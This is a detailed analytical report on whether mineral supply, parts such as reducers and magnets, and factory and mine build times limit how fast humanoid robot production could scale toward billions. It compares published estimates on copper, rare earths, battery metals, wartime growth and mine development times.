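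Most of the iron in average rock, however, is chemically bound to silicon and oxygen in silicate minerals, so magnets and flotation tanks can't separate it. A plant would have to dissolve or melt the rock. Melting takes about 1.7 gigajoules per tonne, so 20 tonnes of rock need about 34 gigajoules. With the energy needed to turn the iron into steel, the total is two to three times what a tonne of steel takes today. Basalt, a common volcanic rock with about 8% iron, would need less energy, and a plant could recover some of the heat. If the plant recovered the iron poorly, it would need more energy per tonne of steel. No one runs such a plant at scale, so this is only a rough estimate that the extra energy would probably be a few times today's use rather than a thousand times.

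Each tonne of iron would also leave about 19 tonnes of waste, which might be a bigger problem than the energy needed, at least where people still lived nearby. Planners might prefer to use less steel. A robot economy that had to melt rock anyway could also extract aluminium from it.

### What scrap could supply

The other source of iron is the steel already in use. Scrapping every building, ship and machine on Earth would yield about 35 billion tonnes, less than half the iron in the ore reserves. In an economy that doubled every year, that extra iron would delay running out of the identified resources by about two months.

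Normally scrap appears only when products wear out. Watari and McLellan (2024), in *Decarbonizing the global steel industry in a resource-constrained future*, put the average life of steel products at 38 years, close to worldsteel's 40, though Wang and colleagues use about 70. If recyclers recover a share r of the steel in products that last L years, and steel use doubles every T years, then

scrap as a share of new steel = r × 2^(−L/T)

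If steel production grows by 3.4% a year, steel stays in use for 38 years and 70–90% of it is then recovered, scrap would supply 20–25% of new steel. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the scrap-based share of production was 21% in 2015. That share had fallen from 30% in 1995, although the supply of old scrap grew from 45 million tonnes in 1950 to 427 million in 2015. China had built so much so recently that its steel was on average less than nine years old, and little of it was ready to be recycled. If steel production doubled every five years, scrap would supply less than 1% of new steel.

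*Reuse, remanufacturing and recycling in the steel sector* cites worldsteel estimates that worn-out products will yield about 600 million tonnes of scrap in 2030, up from 400 million in 2019. Once a country's stock of steel stops growing, scrap can replace most of the ore. Scientific American's *Recycling Could Replace Mining for U.S. Iron Supply* reported on this possibility for the United States.

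Recyclers never get everything back. Watari and McLellan give recovery rates of 50% to 90% depending on the product, and think a rate near 100% is impractical because the last of the scrap is so widely scattered. Pauliuk and colleagues assumed that about 30% of the steel that goes out of use ends up in landfill or stays where it is, in old foundations and disused pipes. Robots would make it cheaper to dig up old pipes, so a robot economy might recover more. It would also need to sort scrap better, since electric furnaces now turn most scrap into construction bars and seldom into the sheet used in cars and machines.

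These losses would determine how much mining a finished economy still needed. If all the identified ore were made into a stock of 295 billion tonnes with an average life of 38 years, 7.8 billion tonnes would wear out each year. At 90% recovery, about 0.8 billion tonnes of that would be lost, half the iron that mines produce now. At 70%, the loss would be 2.3 billion. With the identified ore used up, replacing even the smaller loss would mean processing about 16 billion tonnes of average rock a year, six times the weight of the ore that mines ship today. If nobody replaced the losses, the stock would halve in about 260 years at 90% recovery and in about 90 years at 70%.

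## Metals scarcer than iron: copper, magnets and battery metals

A robot's motors need copper and magnets, and its battery needs lithium and often nickel and cobalt. The world produces far less of these materials than of iron. Robots that would take only a few percent of the world's steel could therefore need many times the current output of magnets.

### What the shortage estimates imply for one robot

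Adamas Intelligence compared the materials in Musk's 10 billion robots with one year's world output of each. The largest multiple was for neodymium magnets, at 186 times yearly output. These magnets are alloys of neodymium, iron and boron that let a small motor exert a large force. The robots would also need 14 times the yearly output of lithium, 13 times that of graphite, 8 times that of cobalt, and 4 times that of both nickel and copper.

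These figures compare a total needed over many years with a single year's output, so they overstate how much factories and mines would have to grow. On Adamas's growth path, factories build about half the robots in 2040 alone. That year's robots would take 93 times the present annual output of magnets and twice that of copper.

Dividing the totals by 10 billion gives the amount in each robot. The table's output and reserve figures come from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which collects them, mostly from the USGS, to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow.

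| Material | 10 billion robots, in years of present output | Amount per robot | Share of world reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4 | 9 kg | 9% |
| Nickel | 4 | 1.5 kg | 11% |
| Lithium | 14 | 0.3 kg | 11% |
| Cobalt | 8 | 0.2 kg | about 20% |
| Neodymium magnets | 186 | 4 kg | about 15% of all rare earths |

The figure of 4 kg of magnets per robot comes from Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* (2026). This figure and the multiple of 186 imply that the world makes about 215,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, enough for 54 million robots if all of them went into robots. Argus Media reports industry estimates of 3.5–4 kg per robot, and another Adamas Intelligence article implies just over 3 kg for a robot with 30–40 joints.

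CRU's figures are close to these for copper and magnets. Nikolic expects 400 million robots a year to use 2.4 million tonnes of copper, or 6 kg each. The 1–2 kg of rare earths he expects in each robot would make roughly 3–7 kg of magnets, since rare earths are about 30% of a magnet's weight. The two firms disagree more about batteries. Nikolic allows 4–8 kg of lithium, nickel and cobalt per robot, while the amounts in the table add up to 2 kg. He may be assuming a larger battery or a spare one.

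Both firms sell analysis of metals markets, and Adamas's article ends with an advertisement for its magnet report, so they have some interest in predicting a dramatic shortage. But Adamas also forecasts that robot production will reach less than 1% of what its calculation assumes. Its managing director gave S&P Global (2026) a less precise figure for magnets, "more than 100 times" current output, which may be the same estimate rounded down.

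S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (Yergin, Pascual and colleagues, 2026) also gives 4–8 kg of copper per robot. By its estimate, a fleet of a billion robots in 2040 would need 1.6 million tonnes that year, about 6% of present demand, and 10 billion would need 16.5 million tonnes. These are yearly flows, so they aren't comparable with Adamas's totals. At 6 kg each, 1.6 million tonnes would supply about 270 million new robots.

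S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) projects that copper demand will rise from 28 to 42 million tonnes a year by 2040, even without robots, and that supply will fall 10 million tonnes short. The study's supporters included the copper miners BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan. These companies would benefit from simpler permitting, which the study describes as essential to opening mines sooner, though it makes no policy recommendations.

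Building a billion robots a year would take about 40% of the copper and nickel now produced, 80% of the cobalt, 1.4 times the lithium and 19 times the magnets. All of these industries except magnets could supply that much by doubling or tripling in size.

### Why poorer ore costs more

A copper mine digs up rock, crushes and grinds it, and separates the copper minerals into a concentrate of about 30% copper, which a smelter turns into metal. The smelter receives much the same concentrate whatever the original ore was like. But the cost of mining and grinding, as with iron, depends on how much rock goes through the mine for each tonne of metal:

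mining cost per tonne of metal ∝ 1 / ore grade

Producing a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore that is 0.5% copper, if no metal is lost. If the ore is 0.25% copper, it takes 400 tonnes, and so about twice as many trucks, crushers and mills.

Binder uses this rule as a compromise between two published results. Fizaine and Court found across 34 metals that energy use over the whole production chain rises more slowly, in proportion to 1/grade to the power 0.6, so halving the grade raises energy use by about 50%. The rise is slower because the chain includes smelting, whose energy use depends less on ore grade. Koppelaar and Koppelaar looked at mining and milling alone and found a steeper rise, because poor ore usually needs finer grinding to free the mineral grains.

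The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% now. In South America, Yergin and colleagues report a fall from 1.3% in 2000 to 0.7%. Chilean grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while the mines' energy use rose 46%, according to a study that Binder cites. Miners still produce far more copper than in 1900, so better machinery has made up for a good deal of the decline. It has done so less well recently, with production costs at the most expensive mines rising 37% between 2019 and 2025.

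### Skinner's barrier

The 1/grade rule holds only where copper forms its own mineral grains. In ore, copper is mostly in sulphide minerals. A mill grinds the rock until the sulphide grains come loose, then adds chemicals that make them stick to air bubbles and float to the surface. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms replace iron or magnesium atoms inside silicate crystals. Grinding can't free them, so a plant would have to break down the crystals chemically.

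Skinner expected a gap between these two forms for scarce metals, but not for one as common as iron. For copper, the border is thought to lie near a grade of 0.1%. According to Binder, miners who cross it would need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nobody has mapped the gap for copper very well, partly because companies have little reason to measure the copper in rock they could never sell.

A rough calculation supports the size of the jump. Average continental crust contains 0.006% copper, so a tonne of copper would take about 17,000 tonnes of rock. Melting that rock at 1.7 gigajoules per tonne would use 28,000 gigajoules, several hundred times the roughly 50 gigajoules it now takes to produce a tonne of new copper. The same method gave 34 gigajoules for a tonne of iron.

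*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about copper. It estimates that 3.6 billion megawatts of solar power would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, at 5.5 tonnes per megawatt, and suggests that better mining technology could extract enough from the crust. Twenty billion tonnes is three to four times what geologists expect in all copper deposits, including undiscovered ones. Most of it would have to come from beyond Skinner's barrier. If melting average rock were the only way to get the copper, it would take about as much energy as the solar plants would produce in five years at full power. An economy able to build on that scale might manage this, but there would be a strong reason to make its wires from a different metal.

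### Copper in an economy 2, 5 or 10 times as large

Binder estimates how far copper ore grades would fall as the economy grew. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper so far. He assumes that nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would require mining another 800 million tonnes. He uses estimates of how much copper lies at each grade to find the grade of the last ore needed, then applies the 1/grade rule.

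| Size of economy | Copper mined since the beginning | Grade of the last ore | Mining capital per tonne, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1,600 million tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 million tonnes | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 million tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

World copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, enough for the first doubling. A fivefold economy needs 3,200 million tonnes beyond what miners have extracted so far. Identified resources are only 2,100 million, so miners would have to find more. A tenfold economy needs 7,200 million, but estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, are only 5,000–6,000 million. The last ore mined would also contain less than 0.2% copper, the practical limit for grinding and flotation. The multiplier of 3.3 is therefore better treated as a minimum, and Binder warns that smooth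 extrapolation probably fails at that point.

The two smaller multipliers may be too high, because they compare the last ore mined in a larger economy with the average ore mined today, and some mines already work ore poorer than that average. The assumption that nearly all the copper is still in use also looks generous, since Yergin and colleagues estimate that recyclers recover only about half the copper in worn-out products. If much of the old copper is in landfills, copying the stock in use would take less than 800 million tonnes. These figures come from an appendix that Binder wrote with heavy help from an AI model and describes as less polished than his main text, so they are reliable to little better than an order of magnitude.

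Relative to present use, copper is hardly scarcer than iron. If mines doubled their output every year from 23 million tonnes, copper reserves would last 4.9 years, compared with 5.3 for iron. All copper resources, including those not yet discovered, would last a little over seven years. After that, iron miners could move on to poorer rock, but copper miners would reach the barrier.

### Aluminium in place of copper

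Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, is the obvious substitute for copper in wiring. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section. But aluminium has a third of copper's density, so the thicker wire still weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. According to Binder, motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones.

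The extra size matters inside a robot's arm, where every joint has to lift the motors beyond it. It matters much less in a transformer, so robot makers could keep using copper while everyone else used less. A billion robots a year at 9 kg of copper each would need 9 million tonnes, so freeing enough for all of them would mean replacing about a third of the copper now used elsewhere.

Replacing all 28 million tonnes of copper used each year with aluminium would require 14 million tonnes, about a fifth of what smelters make now. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so this would use some 210 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 1% of world generation.

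Yergin and colleagues doubt that much more copper can be replaced. They think most of the feasible substitution has already happened, and that dense data centres have no room for the thicker cables aluminium requires. They still list air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and construction as uses where aluminium could replace more copper.

Prices partly support their doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on AI supply chains, Akimitsu (2026) notes that the industry long expected buyers to switch to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. The ratio has been above 3.5 for most of the past five years, but buyers have not switched. Manufacturers have mostly used less copper in each product instead, a practice known as thrifting.

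That record covers moderate price differences and buyers who could still get copper. It is weak evidence of what they would do if copper cost ten times as much as aluminium, as it might in a shortage in a much larger economy. Aluminium could physically replace copper in most uses, and the main drawbacks are added bulk and the need for redesign.

### Nickel, lithium and cobalt

Binder makes similar estimates for other metals. The table shows how much more mining capital a tonne would require in a larger economy.

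| Metal | 2 times today's economy | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths, limited by dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

He calculates that multipliers of this size for metals would slow a self-copying economy only slightly, because mining is a small part of what it takes to build new equipment.

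Nickel gets expensive because so little of it is in rich ore. The best tenth of the grade range holds only 1.7% of the resources, compared with 15–20% for iron and zinc. Almost all cobalt is a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply depends on how much of those metals miners extract. Deep-sea mining could add to the supply of both nickel and cobalt. Loose lumps on the seabed in one zone of the Pacific hold an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, over four times the reserves on land. No company had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because the international rules were unfinished.

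Robots may not need nickel or cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate batteries use neither, and Akimitsu reports that their share of the electric-car battery market rose from about 10% in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. They store less energy per kilogram, so switching to them would probably add 4 or 5 kg to a robot of about 60 kg, based on the 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack that Adamas Intelligence gives for Optimus. The robot could instead carry a smaller battery and recharge more often.

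Lithium is harder to avoid, but the amounts are manageable. Ten billion such packs would hold 23 terawatt-hours. World battery demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025 after growing by more than 35% in a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. Building a billion robots a year would require another 2.3 terawatt-hours of batteries annually, which the industry would add in a little over three years if it kept growing at that rate.

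Robots that work around the clock could need two or more packs each, since Adamas expects a pack to last about eight hours. A robot that stays at one workbench could run from a cable, without a large battery. Robots could also use sodium batteries, which contain no lithium, though they too weigh more for the same energy.

Geology does not seriously limit the supply of graphite, which forms the other electrode in most of these batteries, because manufacturers can make it from petroleum coke. However, China produces more than 90% of the synthetic graphite used in batteries.

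### Dysprosium and the fixed proportions of rare earths

The metals in magnets would be much harder to supply. Besides neodymium, magnets often contain dysprosium, which keeps them from losing their magnetism when a motor gets hot. High-temperature grades are 2–4% dysprosium by weight. Neodymium and dysprosium are both rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar elements that occur together in the ground, so mining dysprosium also brings up the others, in proportions that depend on the deposit.

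World output of all rare earths was about 390,000 tonnes in 2024, counted as oxides. Reserves are about 85–90 million tonnes, enough for more than 200 years at that rate. This figure is misleading for magnets because most of the tonnage is elements that magnet makers hardly use.

A robot with 4 kg of high-temperature magnets contains 80–160 g of dysprosium. Binder estimates that producing a tonne of dysprosium requires mining and processing 50–100 tonnes of mixed rare earths. Each robot would therefore need 4–16 kg of the mixture, and 10 billion robots would need 40–160 million tonnes. The high end is nearly twice the rare-earth reserves.

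Even without dysprosium, the magnets for 10 billion robots would take about 70 million tonnes of the rare-earth mixture, because the main magnet metals, neodymium and the closely related praseodymium, typically make up only about a fifth of it. Known ore could just about supply that many robots, but not a fleet that kept doubling. These reserves probably have more room to grow than those of iron or copper, because companies have spent much less looking for rare earths.

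Miners could throw away or stockpile the elements nobody wants, and Binder's sevenfold cost increase for an economy ten times as large reflects this waste. The cost would matter little to a robot maker at first. The S&P Global report gives a price of over $120,000 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, which must be a mistake for per tonne. At $120,000 per tonne, the oxide for one robot's magnets costs about $170, less than 1% of the price Musk has forecast for a robot.

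Manufacturers can also use less of these elements per magnet. Akimitsu reports that rare-earth use per unit is nearly 30% below its 2010 level. He also cites a US Department of Energy estimate that if the price doubled, certain magnets would contain about 43% less of the heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium. Howley and Wang, in *Rare Earth Magnet Market 2026-2036*, describe one method, changing the boundaries between the tiny crystals in the magnet. Such savings could make dysprosium much less of a problem, but they can't close a 19-fold gap in magnet supply.

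As with steel, recycling would help little until the fleet stopped growing. Once it held steady at 10 billion robots, each lasting seven years, replacements would need 5.7 million tonnes of magnets a year, 27 times what factories make now. Recyclers collect less than 5% of worn-out magnets, mostly because the magnets are small and glued inside other products. Robots retired by the million in a few standard models should be much easier to take apart. Recovering 90% of their magnet metal would cut the need for new rare earths to a tenth.

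### Motors with weaker magnets or none

The cheapest alternative is ferrite, a ceramic magnet made mainly from iron oxide. Its energy product, the usual measure of magnetic energy per unit volume, is about a tenth of a neodymium magnet's. But its field is roughly a third as strong, so a ferrite motor might need to be only two or three times as bulky to produce the same turning force. A robot with ferrite motors would be at least several kilograms heavier, and the motors would have to lift that extra weight too.

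Some carmakers already sell cars with magnet-free motors. Autocar Pro's *EV Motor Supply Chains Shift Away From Rare Earth Reliance* reports that Renault, BMW and Nissan use copper coils on the rotor instead of magnets. The coils need their own power supply, and the motors are usually less efficient in ordinary driving. Induction and reluctance motors also work without magnets but generally perform worse.

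Cars are a poor guide to robot joints, however, because a car has one or two large motors and a humanoid has dozens of small ones. Shrinking a permanent magnet doesn't weaken its field, but shrinking a coil does, because a smaller coil has less room for wire and heat limits how much current each square millimetre of wire can carry. Motors without magnets should therefore suit trucks, cranes and machine tools well, hips and knees less well, and fingers least well.

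Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* discusses coil-based motors and iron-nitride magnets as ways to save rare earths in robots, but says they would raise demand for other materials such as copper. The switch could still be worthwhile. If it doubled the copper in each robot to 18 kg, building a billion robots a year would take about 80% of current copper mine output. Building them with neodymium magnets would take 19 times the current output of those magnets.

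Iron nitride contains no rare earths and could in principle make strong magnets, but the technology is at an early stage. MarkLines' *Rare earth* reports that in January 2026 Niron Magnetics, an American company developing these magnets, announced a joint project with the Indian firm Matter Motor Works on a motor for electric motorcycles. Proterial and Aichi Steel in Japan are also developing magnets without rare earths. None of these projects has yet put a compact humanoid actuator into mass production, so giving up neodymium today would probably make robots heavier or weaker.

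### Export controls and where magnets come from

Governments could restrict the supply of magnets long before the ore ran short. Oxford Economics' *Policy and concentrated supply set to drive rare earth magnet prices* estimates that in 2024 China mined 60% of magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets. When China introduced export controls in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or suspend production, according to the IEA report quoted in Khaleej Times' *Investment in critical minerals falls in 2025*. A shortage of a few kilograms of magnets per vehicle can stop a car factory, and a robot factory would be at least as vulnerable.

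Rare-earth ore is spread more widely than the rare-earth industry. China holds 52% of reserves, Brazil 25% and Australia 7%, but Akimitsu notes that Brazil produces almost none. The IEA lists six steps between the mine and the finished magnet: concentrating the ore, upgrading it chemically, separating it into individual oxides, refining the oxides into metal, alloying the metal and making the magnet. Separation is the most demanding step because the elements behave so much alike. Other countries could build plants for every step, but a new refinery would have to compete with Chinese producers who have two decades of experience and can cut their prices. Akimitsu recommends guaranteed purchases or a minimum price so that investors will fund the plants, and stockpiles to cover the years before the plants open.

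## How fast mines, mills and parts factories can expand

Rare-earth refineries take years to build, as do many of the other plants needed to turn ore into robots. As long as people run the industry, these building times limit how quickly output can grow. The most detailed study of this limit is the Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière, who assume that demand for robots surges while people still run production.

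They estimate the possible output in two ways. One starts from the recent growth of each kind of robot and asks how much past surges in demand sped up the production of other complicated goods. The other looks at how long factories take to build and which parts would run out. For each part in a robot, they calculate

robots per year = world output of the part / number of the part in one robot

The part with the lowest result limits how many robots can be built. The real limit is lower, because other industries would keep buying the same parts. But component makers publish little about their output, so the supply figures may be too low.

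### Reducers, screws and sensors

The reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint, limits production more than any other part. A small motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer lowers the speed and increases the force. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute drives the joint at 60 turns a minute, with nearly 50 times the turning force. The gears have to fit together to within micrometres, because slight looseness at the hip makes the foot wobble.

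A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and Denain and Rivière's parts list has three kinds. The table's number of strain wave gears per robot follows from their output and ceiling figures.

| Reducer | Typical joint | World output per year | Per humanoid | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbow | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
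| Strain wave | wrist, finger | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Supply is this small partly because humanoids need many more reducers than conventional industrial robots do. A conventional industrial robot has at most seven driven joints, while a humanoid has more than 40, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand* (2026).

Denain and Rivière's robot also has fairly simple hands. They think more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers, and cite roughly 50 actuators in each hand of Tesla's current Optimus. Two such hands would have about 100 actuators, more than the 78 that Adamas Intelligence expects in a whole robot, so the 50 may cover both hands. Reducers for fingers are also much smaller than the usual ones, and existing factories may be unable to make enough of them. Still, a robot that stacks boxes in a warehouse doesn't need dexterous hands.

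Several other parts would run short at a few million robots a year:

| Part | Ceiling, humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million each |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

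Most of the remaining parts are far from any limit. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, 31 billion small motion and pressure sensors and tens of billions of bearings. They also make 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, enough for about 870 million packs of the size Optimus uses.

The world's supply of planetary reducers was enough for about 30 times as many humanoids as were made in 2025, but robot makers are quickly approaching that limit. According to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, China's industry ministry counted more than 40,000 humanoids built there in the first half of 2026 and expects over 100,000 for the year. At six planetary reducers each, 100,000 robots would use a fifth of the world's supply. Counterpoint Research counted only 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the same months. Unsold robots might explain part of the gap.

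Parts makers are expanding too. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). The forecast is the company's own, published in a state-owned newspaper, and the automated line EYOU opened in Shanghai was designed for only 100,000 joints a year, according to Kommersant's *Китай запустил первый в мире завод по производству суставов для роботов*. At 40 joints per robot, a million joints would equip only 25,000 humanoids. Kommersant also reports that another Chinese firm, Shuanglin, makes 100,000 roller screws a year and plans to make a million.

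Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, because a reducer plant needs precise machine tools but not the clean rooms of a chip factory. Car suppliers already have some of the skills. 이 (2026) reports in *휴머노이드 양산 경쟁에 정밀 제조업체株 '주목'* that Neooto, a Korean maker of car gears, is moving into humanoid reducers. A new part can still take years, even when the maker knows the process. The same article reports that Hanju Light Metal, which casts aluminium parts for cars, is developing a hollow body shell for humanoids but plans to test its production until 2028 and start selling it in 2029.

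Counts of parts also don't measure how long the parts last. Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, warned that key components in some models can wear out within weeks under heavy load. High-quality drives cost ten times as much as simple ones, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3. If only the better parts survive in a mine or a mill, the maximum number of useful robots is lower than the maximum number of robots of any quality.

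### How long a factory takes to build

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière use it as their main guide because assembling a car is closer to assembling a humanoid than most factory work. They estimate that new robot plants in China would take 6–9 months if cost were no constraint, although 10–12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6–10 months. Ford took 8–10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

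Putting up a factory building is easier than installing the machines, checking that they work to the required precision, correcting the process and training the workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, which Denain and Rivière compare to 20 plants the size of Tesla's Texas factory. They estimate that these plants would take 40,000 workers to build and 40,000–120,000 to run.

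The second estimate may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot RoboFab. At that density, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a higher number, but expect large plants to need fewer workers per square foot. Even 800,000 factory workers would be easy enough to find in China. Training that many would be harder if the plants all opened within a year or two.

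### Production in wartime

Denain and Rivière compared annual growth before and after six shocks to see how much a surge in demand can speed up production. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year.

| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
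| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The usual speed-up is estimated at 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes synthetic rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. Synthetic rubber is the best comparison for a part that hardly anyone makes yet. Even with huge government funding, the American industry took four years to grow from almost nothing. Drones are simple enough that Ukrainian workshops could start making them without proper factories, and production passed 2 million a year.

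Wartime growth could overstate or understate how fast industry could expand to build robots. Governments at war can order a car company to build tanks, which no robot buyer can do. But a robot that could replace a worker would be worth far more to private investors than tanks or shells ever were, so they might invest more than wartime governments did.

### What factories could make by the end of 2030

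Denain and Rivière consider a case where demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year by then and is doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. The wartime speed-ups would raise this to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold. After three years at these rates, output would be 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

To reach the top of that range, humanoid production would have to grow faster than anything in the wartime table for three years in a row. The problem is that the calculation multiplies a growth rate that is already very high, whereas most of the wartime industries started from slow growth. If humanoid output instead grew as fast as American fighter production did during the war, it would reach 4.4 million a year.

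Denain and Rivière's estimates based on factories and parts are lower. Companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. They call 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5–10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and each wave of factories opens on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

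The lower range is cautious, because annual output of 200,000 robots would reach 3.2 million by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months, even without a surge in demand. Denain and Rivière evidently don't expect the trend to last that long. The higher range requires output to triple or nearly quadruple each year, so it depends much more on what suppliers do.

Production of robots simpler than humanoids could grow faster. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for four-legged robots is 8–15 million a year by the end of 2030, and they think factories could make 100–200 million drones a year without reaching any hard limit. If wheeled robots with two arms are good enough for most jobs, counting only humanoids will understate the available robot labour.

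Forecasts of what companies will build are far lower. J.P. Morgan expects the United States to make 300,000–400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026). The bank, too, lists actuators, hands and factory capacity among the bottlenecks.

### The case for a billion a year in five years

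Todd has converted car factories making a billion robots a year in under five years. That is at least a hundred times the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied with what he called wild guesses. He also guessed a billion a year after five years, with people in charge and a wartime level of effort. With superintelligent AI directing everything and governments waiving their rules, he guessed that reaching that rate would take about one year.

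| Estimate | Starting output | Final output | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable | 200,000 | 1.5–3 million | 3 years | 2.0–2.5-fold |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | 200,000 | 5–10 million | 3 years | 2.9–3.7-fold |
| Todd, with car plants | 10,000 | 1 billion | under 5 years | at least 10-fold |
| Todd, without car plants | 10,000 | 1 billion | 17 years | 2-fold |
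| Kokotajlo, people in charge | 10,000 | 1 billion | 5 years | 10-fold |

Kokotajlo based his first guess on combat aircraft. After a quick look at the data, he thought that production had grown about tenfold in one or two years early in the Second World War and then roughly doubled each year. Todd replied that he broadly agreed with the guess, but that wartime industry had not managed tenfold growth five years in a row. If humanoid output grew tenfold in each of the first two years and then doubled in each of the next three, it would rise from 10,000 to 8 million a year.

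Most of the remaining disagreement is about parts. By comparing weights, Todd in effect assumes that suppliers can keep up with the converted assembly plants, though he mentions that some other component, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck. Making a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times what factories make now. Reaching that level would take seven years if reducer output tripled every year, which would be close to the growth of wartime aircraft production, or eleven years if it doubled every year.

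One of Todd's readers made the same point using the car industry as an example. A big car plant depends on rings of suppliers in the region around it, and a single missing part can stop it. The reader thought that robot joints need so much precision and individual calibration that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype as capable as a person and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-evaluation organisation METR, asked him whether a steady yearly doubling should be extrapolated once it had started with good enough robots. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable at that stage, but said that the time needed to make robots durable and cheap to repair is not.

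Carmakers could convert some of their suppliers along with their assembly plants. Conventional automatic gearboxes contain several planetary gear sets, which are larger and less precise than those in robots, but the machine tools and skills for making them already exist on a large scale. This makes repeated threefold growth in reducer production plausible, though neither side has cited a precedent for repeated tenfold growth. Until robots do much of the building themselves, reaching a billion robots a year seems more likely to take ten years than five.

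### Why a mine takes sixteen years

Robot makers would hardly need new mines before 2030. If each humanoid used 4 kg of magnets, building 10 million a year would take about a fifth of the magnets now made, but less than half a percent of the copper and a much smaller share of the steel. New mines become important when production reaches hundreds of millions of robots a year, or when the robots start to build a larger industry.

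Mines that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.8 years to go from discovery to first production, according to *From 6 years to 18 years* by S&P Global analyst Manalo (2025). An S&P Global article on metals for robots gives 17.9 years for the same period, but that figure comes from Manalo (2024), whose sample ended in 2023 and included only gold, copper, nickel and lithium mines.

The latest edition, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), puts the average lead time from discovery at 14 years for 203 working mines and nearly 30 years for 29 projects that have yet to open, or 16 years overall. Manalo's claim that the 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s exaggerates the change, because the sample includes only deposits discovered since 1990. A mine in the sample that opened in 1999 cannot have taken more than about nine years.

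Builders are at work for only a small part of this time. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, divide the average for 127 mines into three stages, in years:

| Metal | Discovery, exploration and studies | From studies to the decision to build | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Copper | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Nickel | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Zinc | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
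| All 127 mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
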